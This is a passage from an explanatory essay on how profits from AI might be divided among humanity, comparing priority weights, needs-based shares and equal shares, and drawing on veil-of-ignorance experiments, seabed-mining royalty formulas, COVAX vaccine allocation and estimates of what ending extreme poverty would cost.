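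To find L, start from the bottom. Raising the poorest person from $1,000 to $2,000 costs $1,000. The remaining $2,000 then raises the two poorest together to $3,000, and the pool is empty. They receive $2,000 and $1,000, and the other two receive nothing. In general, L is the level at which the sum of everyone's shortfalls below L equals the pool:

Σ max(L − wᵢ, 0) = T.

This equation doesn't contain γ, so the trustees of a fund could disagree widely about how much priority the poor deserve and still make the same payments.

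They could also disagree about much else. The difference principle leads to the same division, because no other division raises the worst-off person as high. Utilitarianism does too, if money does less good the more someone has. So does the aim of making holdings as equal as possible, which in an earlier example gave all $20,000 to the poorer of two people. The main opponents are people who think everyone has a claim to an equal share of the pool.

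### When some people cost more to reach

The weight given to the worse off starts to matter when a dollar of benefit costs more to provide to one person than to another. A payment to a remote village without banks may need couriers and guards. Someone with a disability may need $2 of equipment and care to gain what another person gets from $1. Since the poorest people are often the hardest to reach, a global fund would probably face this problem constantly.

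Suppose Ada and Bola each have $1,000, the pool is $3,000, and every dollar that reaches Bola costs the fund $2. At the best division, the last dollar of spending has to do equal good in both places. For Ada it buys one dollar, worth a^(−γ), where a is her final income. For Bola it buys half a dollar, worth b^(−γ)/2. Setting these equal gives

b/a = 2^(−1/γ).

| Priority weight γ | Ada ends with | Bola ends with | Bola's level compared with Ada's | Spent on Bola |
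|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 25% | $0 |
| 1 | $3,000 | $1,500 | 50% | $1,000 |
| 2 | $2,485 | $1,757 | 71% | $1,515 |
| 5 | $2,189 | $1,906 | 87% | $1,811 |
| No limit | $2,000 | $2,000 | 100% | $2,000 |

With γ = 0.5, Bola gets nothing, though she is as poor as Ada. As γ grows without limit, the fund spends as much as it needs to keep the two equal, as the difference principle would require. If a dollar of benefit to Bola cost c times as much as a dollar of benefit to Ada, and Bola received anything, her final level would be c^(−1/γ) times Ada's.

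If the two women had started with nothing, γ = 1 would split the *spending* equally between them, leaving Bola with half as much benefit. Because Bola is more expensive to help, she would get more than half the money if γ were above 1 and less than half if it were below 1. People who accept this formula and think a disabled person should get more money than others are therefore committed to a γ above 1.

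### Risk within one life

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object that the priority view overlooks the difference between trade-offs within one person's life and trade-offs between people.

Suppose Ana will soon be at level 20 or level 80, with equal chances, and can take only one of two medicines now. The first would help only at level 20, raising her to 30, and the second only at level 80, raising her to 95. The second has the higher expected benefit, 7.5 against 5, so she could reasonably choose it. But with γ = 1 the rise from 20 to 30 is worth more than twice as much as the rise from 80 to 95, so a doctor who followed the formula would give her the first. That seems wrong, because the choice affects only Ana.

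If instead Ana is certain to be at 20 and another patient, Ben, is certain to be at 80, it makes sense to help Ana. She could complain if the doctor passed her over for someone better off. Yet the formula treats both cases the same. Critics conclude that it ignores the separateness of persons, the fact that a gain to Ben does not make up for a loss to Ana.

*In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) instead presents priority as a plausible response to the separateness of persons. On this account, the priority view may overlook the unity of a single life, but that isn't obviously a flaw in a theory about how to divide things between people. A prioritarian can also use the formula to judge how good an outcome is while accepting that doctors have other reasons for acting, such as respect for what Ana wants.

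Not everyone accepts these replies. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defines the view in terms of risk and defends its central principle, but argues that the view as a whole fails. But O’Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses a case that Otsuka himself discovered, which prioritarians can explain and egalitarians seem unable to explain.

The objection is fairly minor for an AI fund, because such a fund would mostly divide money between people whose incomes already differ. It would matter more if the fund offered insurance. The formula could lead the fund to buy someone more cover against losing her job to AI than she would choose for herself, leaving her with less money in good years.

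### Choosing γ

Parfit offers no value for γ and thinks people have to use their judgement. In one of his examples, which outcome is better depends on γ. Two continents don't know of each other, and either people on one are at 100 and people on the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. With γ = 1 the unequal world is slightly better, and with γ = 2 the equal one is.

One way to test a value of γ is to ask how much waste it would justify. With γ = 1, taking $1 from someone who has $100,000 is worthwhile if at least one cent of it reaches someone who has $1,000. With γ = 2, a hundredth of a cent is enough. Many people who find γ = 2 reasonable when one neighbour earns twice as much as another would probably reject it here.

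The formula also depends on where the scale of well-being begins. Someone at 20 is twice as well off as someone at 10, but if the scale began ten units lower, the same two people would be at 30 and 20, and the worse-off person would get less extra weight. Income has a natural zero, but zero well-being is hard to define.

These are real difficulties, but rival views have them too. Someone who values both equality and the total benefit has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and utilitarians who set γ at 0 have also chosen a value. A fund could publish what it would pay under several values of γ. Where delivery costs are about the same, people would have no reason to argue over which value to use.

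### Incentives to stay poor

Levelling up takes people's incomes as given, but people may respond to the payments. In the four-person example, suppose the person on $2,000 finds work that pays another $500. The fund can now raise the common level from $3,000 to $3,250, so he keeps only $250 of his extra earnings. The other $250 goes to the poorest person as a larger payment. If a million people shared the common level, he would keep a twentieth of a cent. Levelling up is then almost a 100% tax on the earnings of everyone who receives a payment, and it gives them a strong reason to hide income.

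A prioritarian need not accept this outcome. Prioritarians judge a scheme by the incomes people end up with after reacting to it, so it counts against a scheme if recipients work less under it. One remedy is to withdraw payments gradually, such as by 30 cents for each extra dollar earned. Another is to base payments on something people can't easily change, such as the average income of their district. Both send some money to people who aren't among the poorest, and how much of that to accept depends on the weight γ, even if delivery costs are equal.

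Incentives can also be a reason to let some people have more. On the priority view, extra pay for engineers is an improvement if it leaves everyone better off, even though strict equal shares would forbid it.

### Rawls and the choice of principles for AI

Rawls reached his difference principle through the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Beitz later extended it to the whole world. In 2020, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed that people choose principles for AI in the same way. Google DeepMind (2020) presented the veil as a way to find fair principles among people with different values. The worry was that developers would otherwise build their own morality into systems that everyone uses.

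Rawls meant his principles of justice to apply to the basic structure of society, its main political and economic institutions. In a 2022 essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel argued that AI increasingly shapes how these institutions work, so egalitarian norms, including particular attention to the worst off, apply to AI too.

It is less certain that Rawls's principle binds an AI company. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that some philosophers limit the basic structure to institutions with legal power to coerce, which leaves out private corporations. Others look at how profound an institution's effects are. On the first view, Rawls's principle would apply to the taxes on OpenAI's profits but not to what OpenAI does with its after-tax profits.

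#### The harvesting experiment

Gabriel then helped study what people actually choose. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies and analysed responses from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant harvested trees in a group of four and earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest. The other three members were computer programs, though in four of the five studies participants believed they were human. Each member had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. Participants chose how an AI assistant would add to the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or it could help the most disadvantaged players. The researchers randomly assigned people to choose either before they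 learned which field was theirs (behind the veil) or afterwards.

| Study | What was different | People analysed | Odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged, veil compared with no veil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version, with outcomes in bar charts | 209 | 9.3 times as high |
| 2 | Basic version, larger sample | 776 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | Live game in which people moved a figure around | 707 | 2.2 times |
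| 4 | People knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 times |
| 5 | "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | 196 | No significant difference |

These are odds ratios, not ratios of percentages. If half of those who knew their field had chosen to help the disadvantaged, a ratio of 2.6 would imply that about 72% of those behind the veil did so. A chart in Gabriel and McKee's *How can we build human values into AI?* (2023) shows the veil group at almost 75%. They describe the comparison group inconsistently, as both almost 25% and about half the veil group's figure.

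After the game, the researchers gave people a new field and asked whether they would make the same choice again. In study 2, some of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now have earned more by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and stood to gain by switching, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept their choice.

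Behind the veil, each field was equally likely, so a selfish player who didn't mind risk would have asked for the largest total harvest. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that people behind a veil would maximise the overall return, while Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Caution could explain the results, but by the researchers' measure, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in the veil group's choices in study 1. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because people explained their choices afterwards and may have been justifying themselves. Oddly, people were still more likely to help the disadvantaged when they knew they were helping bots.

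The fifth study fits the theory least well. Gabriel and McKee describe the preference for helping the disadvantaged as consistent across all five studies, but in the paper the veil had no significant effect once neutral labels replaced the descriptions. With 196 people, the study may have been too small to detect an effect, or the word "disadvantaged" may have produced part of the effect in the other four.

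The experiment is suggestive evidence for the priority reading. The assistant gathered fewer trees in sparse fields, so helping the worst off reduced the total harvest, which is when γ matters. People who still chose to help the worst off gave them at least some extra weight. But because there were only two options, their choices don't show whether they wanted moderate priority, the difference principle or more equality. They were also directing an assistant's labour with a small bonus at stake, not dividing a company's profits among eight billion people. In the Nautilus interview *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept and said that such experiments can't replace democratic decisions.

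No one appears to have repeated the experiment directly with new human participants, and related studies don't all agree. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang, Greene and Bazerman in which reasoning behind a veil led people to favour the greater good. They also cite work by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who offered people more than two principles and found support for a hybrid: guarantee everyone a minimum, then maximise. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes one of those experiments, in which 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle of income distribution, and then reruns it with AI agents in place of the students. The agents' judgements could differ from the students' and varied with the underlying model and the language, so they are a poor substitute for asking people.

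### A draft formula for the seabed

Governments have already tried to write priority for the worse off into a rule for sharing money with all of humanity. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters to benefit humanity as a whole, which is close to what AI developers have promised. The International Seabed Authority, whose members are 167 states and the European Union, would collect the royalties. Its 2022 policy brief, *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining*, presents three draft formulas for dividing them.

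The brief gives two reasons for sharing. Humanity owns the minerals in common, and the Convention also requires particular consideration for the interests and needs of developing countries. The original formula combines the two by giving each country a score,

population × (average income of all member states ÷ the country's own average income)^η,

and a share of the money in proportion to its score. The exponent η does the job of γ. If η is 0, incomes drop out and the formula becomes equal shares per person. If η is 1, a person in a country half as rich counts twice as much.

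The geometric formula uses the square root of each country's score. A third version adds a floor and a ceiling to the original. With η = 1, the brief's figures include these:

| Country | Average income | Share of population | Share of money, original formula | Share of money, geometric formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1,916 | 20.51% | 27.72% | 7.23% |
| China | $9,320 | 21.23% | 5.90% | 3.34% |
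| Somalia | $107 | 0.22% | 5.41% | 3.19% |
| Nauru | $12,026 | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% | 0.0042% |

Out of every $1 billion, India would get $277 million under the original formula and $72 million under the geometric one. According to the brief, the geometric formula produces the lowest inequality and the greatest social welfare. But the brief's measure of inequality compares states, and the formula's square root shrinks the shares of populous countries far more than those of tiny ones. Anyone who applied the priority view to individuals would have to reject the result, because people in Nauru would get more than ten times as much per head as people in India, although average income in Nauru is about six times higher.

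Even the original formula is a compromise. If delivery costs were equal, levelling up would send all the money to the poorest first. Of the countries the brief lists, Somalia would receive everything until its average income reached $500, the level of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the draft formulas, every state gets something, even Monaco, where average income is over $180,000. Giving every state a share makes sense if the minerals belong to everyone, but it doesn't follow from priority alone. The formulas also use national averages, so a poor person in a rich country counts as rich. And because the money goes to governments, there is no guarantee that it would reach Somalia's poorest people.

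The Authority found that raising η from 1 to 2 would reduce more countries' shares than it increased. On the priority view, this is no objection to the higher value, because what matters is how badly off the gainers are, not how many states gain. But it could be a serious obstacle to an agreement among states with an equal say.

Nobody has yet received money under any of these formulas. As of February 2026, the Authority had not approved any contract for commercial extraction, according to Greenpeace (2026), which campaigns against seabed mining. A study commissioned by Greenpeace predicts that developing countries would get only "meagre, token payments", and the Authority concedes in its own brief that early returns to many countries would be very small. Before sharing anything, the Authority would have to cover its running costs and set aside money for developing countries whose mineral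 exports lost value because of the mining.

The small sums are one reason to consider a Seabed Sustainability Fund, which would pay for work such as ocean research and training instead of sending cash to governments. Some delegations wanted it to cover climate change and infectious diseases as well. The fund would need no income weights, but it would give priority to the worse off only if it chose the projects that helped them most. It would probably do so by funding a malaria vaccine but not by funding a survey of deep-sea sponges.

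## Shares according to need

On the priority view, the worst-off person always has the strongest claim to the next dollar, however rich everyone becomes. The needs reading is different because a claim based on need ends once the person can meet that need.

The philosopher David Wiggins held that someone needs a thing, in the sense that matters morally, if they will be harmed without it, whatever else could realistically change in the meantime. A diabetic needs insulin, but not a particular brand if another works as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that people also use the word in a weaker sense, for whatever serves some purpose. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Brian Barry thought all needs were of this weaker kind, so that a need matters only because of the purpose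 it serves. Wiggins replied that avoiding harm is part of what it means to need food, not a separate purpose.

David Miller has a broader idea of harm, in which people are harmed if they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. On this view, food is a basic need everywhere, and literacy is one in any technologically advanced society.

People can need things they don't want, as a toddler needs vegetables, and can badly want a painting without needing it. Need is also different from being badly off. A grieving widower with plenty of money may be worse off than his neighbours, but he needs nothing a fund could buy him.

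Colton argues in *To Have a Need* that needs also include things that reduce danger. This seems right. Someone who goes without a vaccine may never catch the disease, but it would be odd to conclude that she didn't need the vaccine.

### From needs to shares

A guaranteed minimum income would help many people meet their needs, but it sets the same minimum for everyone. Suppose Farid, Gita and Hugo each need $2,000 a year for food and shelter, and Hugo also needs $10,000 of kidney treatment. Farid has $1,500, Gita has $1,000 and Hugo has $10,500. A guaranteed minimum of $2,000 would give Farid $500 and Gita $1,000. Hugo would get nothing, although he is $1,500 short of what he needs.

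On the needs reading, each person's share is the cost of meeting their needs, c, less what they can already cover, a:

share = max(c − a, 0).

People who can cover their own needs get zero. The pool needed to pay everyone in full is

N = Σ max(cᵢ − aᵢ, 0),

which is $3,000 for these three people. The equation looks like the one for levelling up under the priority view, but there the size of the pool determined the level that people reached. Here the level depends on each person's needs, so N will match the pool, T, only by luck.

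### When the pool is too small

If the fund has only $1,500, the formula doesn't determine who should get it. Here are three possible rules:

| | Shortfall | Proportional cuts | Largest shortfall first | Most people fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | $500 | $250 | $0 | $500 |
| Gita | $1,000 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Hugo | $1,500 | $750 | $1,000 | $0 |

With proportional cuts, everyone gets half of what they lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this still leaves the people with the largest claims furthest from having enough. Hugo would be $750 short and Farid $250.

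Starting with the largest shortfall leaves all three $500 short. But this rule could, for example, use up a health budget on very ill patients whom treatment would help only slightly, leaving nothing for patients whom doctors could cure.

Fully meeting the needs of as many people as possible means starting with those whose needs cost least to meet. That makes sense when partial help is useless, as half a course of antibiotics may be. As a general policy, though, it would routinely leave out disabled people because their needs cost more.

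All three rules also measure need in dollars, which is a poor guide to harm. Malaria tablets that cost $5 may save a child's life, while $1,500 of dental work may only relieve some discomfort. The philosopher Roger Crisp would give a gain more weight the greater the person's initial need. This is essentially the priority formula applied to needs, and it also requires choosing a weight. Curing enough people's minor headaches could also outweigh a kidney transplant. Crisp therefore sets trivial needs aside until the fund has dealt with the serious ones, but he admits that the key question is where to draw the line between them.

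A company that promised to distribute money according to need would therefore still have to choose a rule for dividing it when there isn't enough to meet everyone's needs, and that choice could matter as much to Hugo as the promise.

### The same fruit, needed or liked

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) tested whether people divide things differently when the recipients need them. They asked respondents to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between two men, Jones and Smith, who couldn't trade afterwards. In the first version, both men cared only about getting as much of a vitamin as possible. Jones's body got 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados, while Smith's got 50 milligrams from either fruit.

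Respondents chose from five divisions. If Jones gets 8 grapefruit and Smith gets the other 4 and all the avocados, each absorbs 800 milligrams. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados produces the largest total, 1,800 milligrams, but Jones then absorbs twice as much as Smith.

Another group read a version about taste, in which Jones hated avocados but would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit, and Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. The answers were very different, even though the numbers were the same. In further versions, the researchers made the fruit less useful or less attractive to Smith.

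| Version | Respondents | Chose equal benefit | Gave Jones all the grapefruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need, Smith absorbs 50 mg per fruit | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Need, 20 mg | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Need, 9.1 mg | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Taste, Smith would pay 50 cents a pound | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Taste, 20 cents | 102 | 6% | 47% |

Most people gave Smith more fruit to compensate when his metabolism got worse, but far fewer did when he merely liked the fruit less. Economists and economics students in the United States and Israel answered the first version almost the same way as the main group.

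The results suggest that many people see need as a reason for unequal shares and give much less weight to taste. But the question was hypothetical and involved only two people. Both men always wanted more of the vitamin and could never have enough, so the experiment is about sharing something scarce and doesn't test the whole needs rule.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also warn that real cases are seldom so easy to classify. They borrow Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could count as a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. An AI researcher's request for 10,000 hours of computing power is similarly hard to classify. She needs it for her project, but she would probably suffer no serious harm without it.

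### Needs that could absorb the whole pool

When Smith got 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equal benefit would have left Jones with 2 of the 24 fruits, and most respondents no longer chose it. They seem to have thought that meeting Smith's need could take too much from Jones.

Philosophers call this the bottomless pit. If a treatment cost $10 million per person a year, treating 35,000 people would use up the entire $350 billion that Sanders's fund might pay out annually. AI could make the problem worse by helping scientists discover expensive treatments. Nobody can need a treatment before it exists, but afterwards people who go without it suffer preventable harm.

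One reply is that a fund can give a need great weight and still refuse to meet it when doing so would take too much from other people. Dworkin's imaginary insurance market offers a way to set the limit, based on what people would pay to insure against each need. Few would give up half their income to insure against a very rare disease. This is a sensible way to control costs, but shares would no longer depend on need alone. Someone with a condition that people wouldn't have insured against could need treatment as badly as anyone and still have no claim to it.

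### When the pool is more than enough

Suppose meeting the world's unmet needs would cost $1 trillion a year and the AI pool is $10 trillion. The needs rule covers only the first $1 trillion, so the pool's owners could keep the other $9 trillion and everyone would still have received everything they are owed under the rule.

Sharing according to need leaves open who should get whatever remains once every need is met. For most pools of money this hardly matters, because there is rarely enough to meet every need. It matters for AI because developers are talking about systems that could do most paid work. Marx expected distribution "to each according to his needs" only once production had become abundant. Abundance makes it possible to follow his principle in full, but it also creates a surplus.

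The rule also fits the pledges badly in this case. Anyone who can already cover their needs would get nothing, while the pledges are to benefit "all of humanity". A developer could reply that everyone benefits from knowing the fund would help them if they fell ill, but that benefit is rather small when $9 trillion is left over.

Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, considers a rule she calls surplus-egalitarianism, which meets needs first and then divides the remainder equally. Under this rule everyone in the world would get nearly $1,100 from the $9 trillion. Earlier economists had put people behind a veil of ignorance about their own tastes and found that equal division gave the highest expected welfare if those people disliked risk and all tastes were equally likely. Tesfatsion adds subsistence needs to the model. The combination is sensible, but people's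 needs don't justify dividing the remainder equally.

#### Whether needs rise with wealth

Defenders of the needs reading can reply that there may be no surplus, because needs grow as a society gets richer. Many people now regard central heating and internet access as needs, although both were once luxuries. Miller's definition allows for this. Many poverty lines are also set as a percentage of the median income, so they rise as it does.

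But needs of this kind grow too slowly to use up the money. Suppose a decent life costs half the median income, and a fund gives everyone an extra $1,000. The median rises by $1,000 and the cost of a decent life by $500, so everyone who couldn't afford a decent life is $500 closer to affording one.

The reply is even weaker if the gains are concentrated. If nearly all the income from AI went to the richest 1%, the median and measured needs would barely change, and the rule would let the richest keep the surplus. Cheaper medicine and food could even increase the surplus by reducing the cost of meeting needs.

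Counting needs that rise with a country's wealth would favour people in rich countries. If a decent life requires a smartphone in Zurich but not in a village in Niger, a person without one has a claim in Zurich but not in the village. A fund for all of humanity should probably count only basic needs, which increase much less as people get richer.

Amartya Sen worried that concentrating on minimum requirements could weaken opposition to inequality in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that redistribution from rich to poor may be necessary to meet basic needs. That is true today, but once the fund had met everyone's needs, it would no longer be a reason to redistribute further.

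### Finding out what people need

James Griffin imagined a group of scholars choosing between exercise equipment, which would meet a need for health, and a bigger library, which they only want. If they prefer the library, it would be strange to insist on giving them the equipment. A fund could avoid some of this paternalism by basing payments on people's needs but letting them decide how to spend the money. It could also consult them about which needs to count. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, who regard physical health and autonomy as the two basic needs, want people in need to take part in such decisions.

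The calculation would still require a list of needs with prices. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, points out that even relativists rarely deny that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but they object when someone specifies what would prevent it. A list vague enough to satisfy them is little help for setting a budget. Some needs, such as the close relationships that Doyal and Gough include, also have no sensible price because a fund can't buy them.

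Testing would be intrusive because an official would have to see both Hugo's medical records and his bank statements to apply the formula. Hugo would also have a reason to exaggerate his costs and hide his income. Yaari and Bar-Hillel avoided this problem by considering only people who feel morally obliged to tell the truth, but a real fund couldn't limit itself to such people. As under levelling up, Hugo would have little reason to earn more.

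Even a test carried out honestly would miss some people in need. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 are in need, and officials correctly judge nine out of ten of them and nine out of ten of everyone else. They pay 90 people who are in need and 90 who aren't, so half the money is wasted and ten people in need get nothing. A stricter test would save money but probably miss more people in need.

These errors and the cost of testing are good reasons to pay everyone in a town where most people are in need. Free services such as dialysis can also help, because hardly anyone asks for them without needing them.

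### How COVAX divided vaccines

In the COVID-19 pandemic, the choice between equal shares and need affected who got vaccines first. In *Fair allocation mechanism for COVID-19 vaccines through the COVAX Facility*, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) set out how COVAX, an international scheme to buy and distribute vaccines, would divide them among countries. Each participating country would get enough doses for 3% of its population, and then more until every country had reached 20%. A country of 10 million people would get enough for 2 million, however severe its outbreak.

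COVAX would consider each country's risk only after that. Even then, according to *Allocation Mechanism for COVAX Facility Vaccines* (2020), a higher risk would only bring deliveries forward, probably by weeks, and only if supplies were severely short.

WHO argued that the virus threatened every country and that nobody could predict where it would be worst. Fixed percentages would also let governments and manufacturers plan, and encourage more countries to join. WHO thought that 20% would cover most of the people at highest risk, including health workers and people over 65, so the equal percentages were partly an estimate of need. Gavi, one of the organisations running COVAX, gives a similar reason for the first 3% in *How can we make fair and equitable access reality*. Frontline health and care workers made up at most about 3% of any country's population, so doses for 3% should have been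 enough to protect them everywhere.

In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation*, Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) proposed the Fair Priority Model instead. It has three phases:

1. Doses go first where each would prevent the most years of life lost to early death. Every country uses the same reference life expectancy, so short lives in poor countries don't count against them.
2. The model also considers how far each dose would reduce poverty and prevent losses of national income.
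3. Countries with the highest transmission rates come first, until every country has enough to stop the virus spreading.

Emanuel and colleagues argued that equal concern doesn't mean sending the same percentage to every country. Nobody would distribute HIV drugs by population regardless of how many people had HIV. Herzog, Norheim and colleagues (2021) applied this argument in *Covax must go beyond proportional allocation of covid vaccines*, asking why scarce doses should go to New Zealand, which had had 25 deaths, when other countries had had thousands. They accepted that COVAX's plan was much better than letting rich countries hoard vaccines, and cited a model in which it prevented nearly twice as many deaths.

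The Fair Priority Model isn't a pure needs rule either, since it is closer to minimising total harm than to starting with the largest shortfall. Because it counts the harm each dose would prevent, a country with a severe outbreak but few working clinics could rank below one with a milder outbreak and better clinics.

WHO's point about uncertainty was also stronger than its critics acknowledged. In January 2021, Herzog and colleagues listed Thailand among the countries at relatively low risk, but it had a severe outbreak that summer. Their model allows for new forecasts, but vaccines take weeks to deliver and to work.

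The other dispute was about what governments would accept. WHO's chief scientist warned that anyone who proposed a very idealistic model might "be left with nothing". Experts interviewed for *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* thought the 20% rule had helped persuade countries to join, though some wanted COVAX to reconsider it because it ignored need. Herzog and colleagues doubted that 20% gave rich countries much incentive, since they could buy far more doses directly from manufacturers. An AI company giving away its own money wouldn't have to persuade rich countries to join, so this defence of equal percentages would matter mainly if governments pooled their AI revenue.

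Rich countries largely bypassed COVAX, as the scheme's independent allocation group complained in WHO's *Achieving 70% COVID-19 Immunization Coverage by Mid-2022*. *Which countries need COVID-19 vaccines the most?* reports that six months after the first vaccine approval, 43% of people in high-income countries had received a vaccination, compared with 1% in low-income countries. COVAX's own rule worsened some of this inequality. Some wealthy countries with large supply deals were eligible for its doses while some poorer countries received none, according to FDAnews' *COVAX Reallocates COVID-19 Vaccines to Countries with Lowest Coverage*.

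COVAX changed its allocation rule in the autumn of 2021. It reserved its entire October supply for countries with low vaccine coverage, counting doses from every source, according to WHO's *What Needs to Change to Enhance Covid-19 Vaccine Access*. FDAnews put the first month's deliveries under the new method at 75 million doses for 49 countries. COVAX now subtracted what each country could already cover, though it didn't adopt the Fair Priority Model's measure of harm.

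## The same money divided three ways

Ines, Jun, Kofi, Lena and Marc have $10,000 to divide among themselves. Their yearly incomes are $1,000, $2,000, $4,000, $8,000 and $35,000. Basic needs cost $3,000 a year for each of them except Lena, whose disability raises her costs to $11,000.

| | Income | Cost of needs | Equal shares | Priority (by income) | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.67 | 2 |
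| Jun | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Kofi | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lena | 8 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Marc | 35 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left over | | | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Equal shares give each of the five people 2 out of the 10. Priority to the worse off raises the lowest incomes first. Raising Ines to Jun's income costs 1, and raising both of them to Kofi's costs another 4. The remaining 5 raises all three by 1.67 each, to 5.67. Lena already has more than that, so she gets nothing.

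On the needs reading, Ines is short by 2, Jun by 1 and Lena by 3. Covering these shortfalls takes 6, and nobody has a claim to the other 4.

Lena does badly under priority only because the calculation ranks people by income. Suppose it ranked them by what they have left after the extra costs of a disability, as a rough measure of well-being. Lena's extra costs of 8 equal her whole income, so she would have 0 left and be the worst off of the five. Levelling up would then bring the four poorest to 4.25 each by giving 4.25 to Lena, 3.25 to Ines, 2.25 to Jun and 0.25 to Kofi. Lena would now get the most under both priority and need, but priority would still use the whole pool, while need would use only 6.

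Equal shares leave Lena 1 short of what she needs and give 2 to Marc, who needs nothing. Yet if the five voted only for their own benefit, equal shares would win against either alternative. Kofi, Lena and Marc all get more from equal shares than from priority by income, so they would outvote Ines and Jun. In a vote between equal shares and need, Jun, Kofi and Marc would choose equal shares, Lena would choose need, and Ines would get 2 either way.

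### $350 billion a year

Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI fund would pay out $350 billion a year at its estimated value of $7 trillion. His office is right that this comes to more than $1,000 for everyone in America. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a US population of 342,620,143 on July 1, 2026, so each person would get $1,022.

The same page projects a world population of 8.2 billion for that month, so an equal world share would be $43. With the United Nations projection of 8.30 billion, reported in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), the share would be $42.

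Priority and need would both send the money to much poorer people. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) counts 811 million people, about one in ten, who live on less than $3.00 a day. If the whole $350 billion reached them, each would get an average of $432 a year. Under equal world shares, they would together get about a tenth of the money.

These counts are estimates, and new surveys often change them. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives a count of 826 million for 2026, which would reduce the average payment to $424. In March, the World Bank (2026) raised its figure for 2024 by about 8 million, to 847 million, mainly because of a new survey from Pakistan.

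The $3.00 poverty line is in international dollars at 2021 prices. According to Our World in Data, one international dollar buys what one US dollar bought in the United States in 2021. The $350 billion is in ordinary dollars, which buy more in poor countries when exchanged at market rates. If prices in a village are 40% of American prices, and we ignore inflation since 2021, $432 a year would buy what $2.96 a day buys in the United States, so even someone who started with nothing would almost reach the poverty line. The equal world share of $43 a year would buy what 29 cents a day buys in the United States.

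### The cost of ending extreme poverty

Most people below the line already have some income, so lifting them to it should cost less than paying each of them $3.00 a day. *What Would It Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) puts the world's total shortfall at 0.08% of global output, or about $86 billion a year based on 2023 output of $107 trillion. The paper uses an older poverty line of $2.15 a day at 2017 prices.

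If officials knew everyone's income, $86 billion would be enough to bring everyone up to that line, the first stage of levelling up under the priority view. A $350 billion pool could pay for this four times over, so the fund could keep raising the minimum.

But officials don't know everyone's income. Household surveys typically cover 0.001% to 0.01% of a country's population, and recipients could hide income. Sahoo and colleagues therefore asked what it would cost to reduce poverty if officials relied only on facts they could plausibly check, such as a household's location, size and appliances.

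The researchers used surveys from 23 countries that together have half the world's extremely poor people. In each country, they trained a computer model on 60% of the households to set payments from facts about each household, then tested the payments on the other 40%. They aimed to reduce the poverty rate in every country to 1% rather than zero, because finding the last few poor households would mean paying almost everybody.

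| Method, for the 23 countries | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information, for the same reduction in the shortfall | $31 billion |
| Payments that vary with each household's circumstances | $170 billion |
| One payment size per country, for selected households | $243 billion |
| The same payment to everyone within a country | About $330 billion |
| $2.15 a day (2017 prices) to everyone | About $900 billion |

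Imperfect targeting thus multiplies the cost by 5.5. This multiple ranges from 2.4 to 13.6 across countries, and targeting is hardest where poor people are a small minority. In Malawi, where about 70% of people are below the poverty line, paying everyone the same amount costs little more than targeting the payments.

Sahoo and colleagues extrapolated from these countries to the rest of the world and estimated that reducing the global poverty rate to 1% would cost $318 billion a year, in 2023 dollars. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed.

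#### Whether $350 billion would be enough

The pool exceeds $318 billion by $32 billion, but a 10% rise in dollar costs since 2023 would eliminate that margin. The surveys also tend to miss refugees and displaced people. Paying all of them $2.15 a day would cost up to another 0.04% of world output, or about $43 billion.

The higher poverty line makes a bigger difference. In the 23 countries, reaching a 1% poverty rate at the newer line of $3.00 costs $268 billion, or 1.6 times as much as at the older line. If that ratio held worldwide, the total cost would be about $500 billion, which is $150 billion more than the pool.

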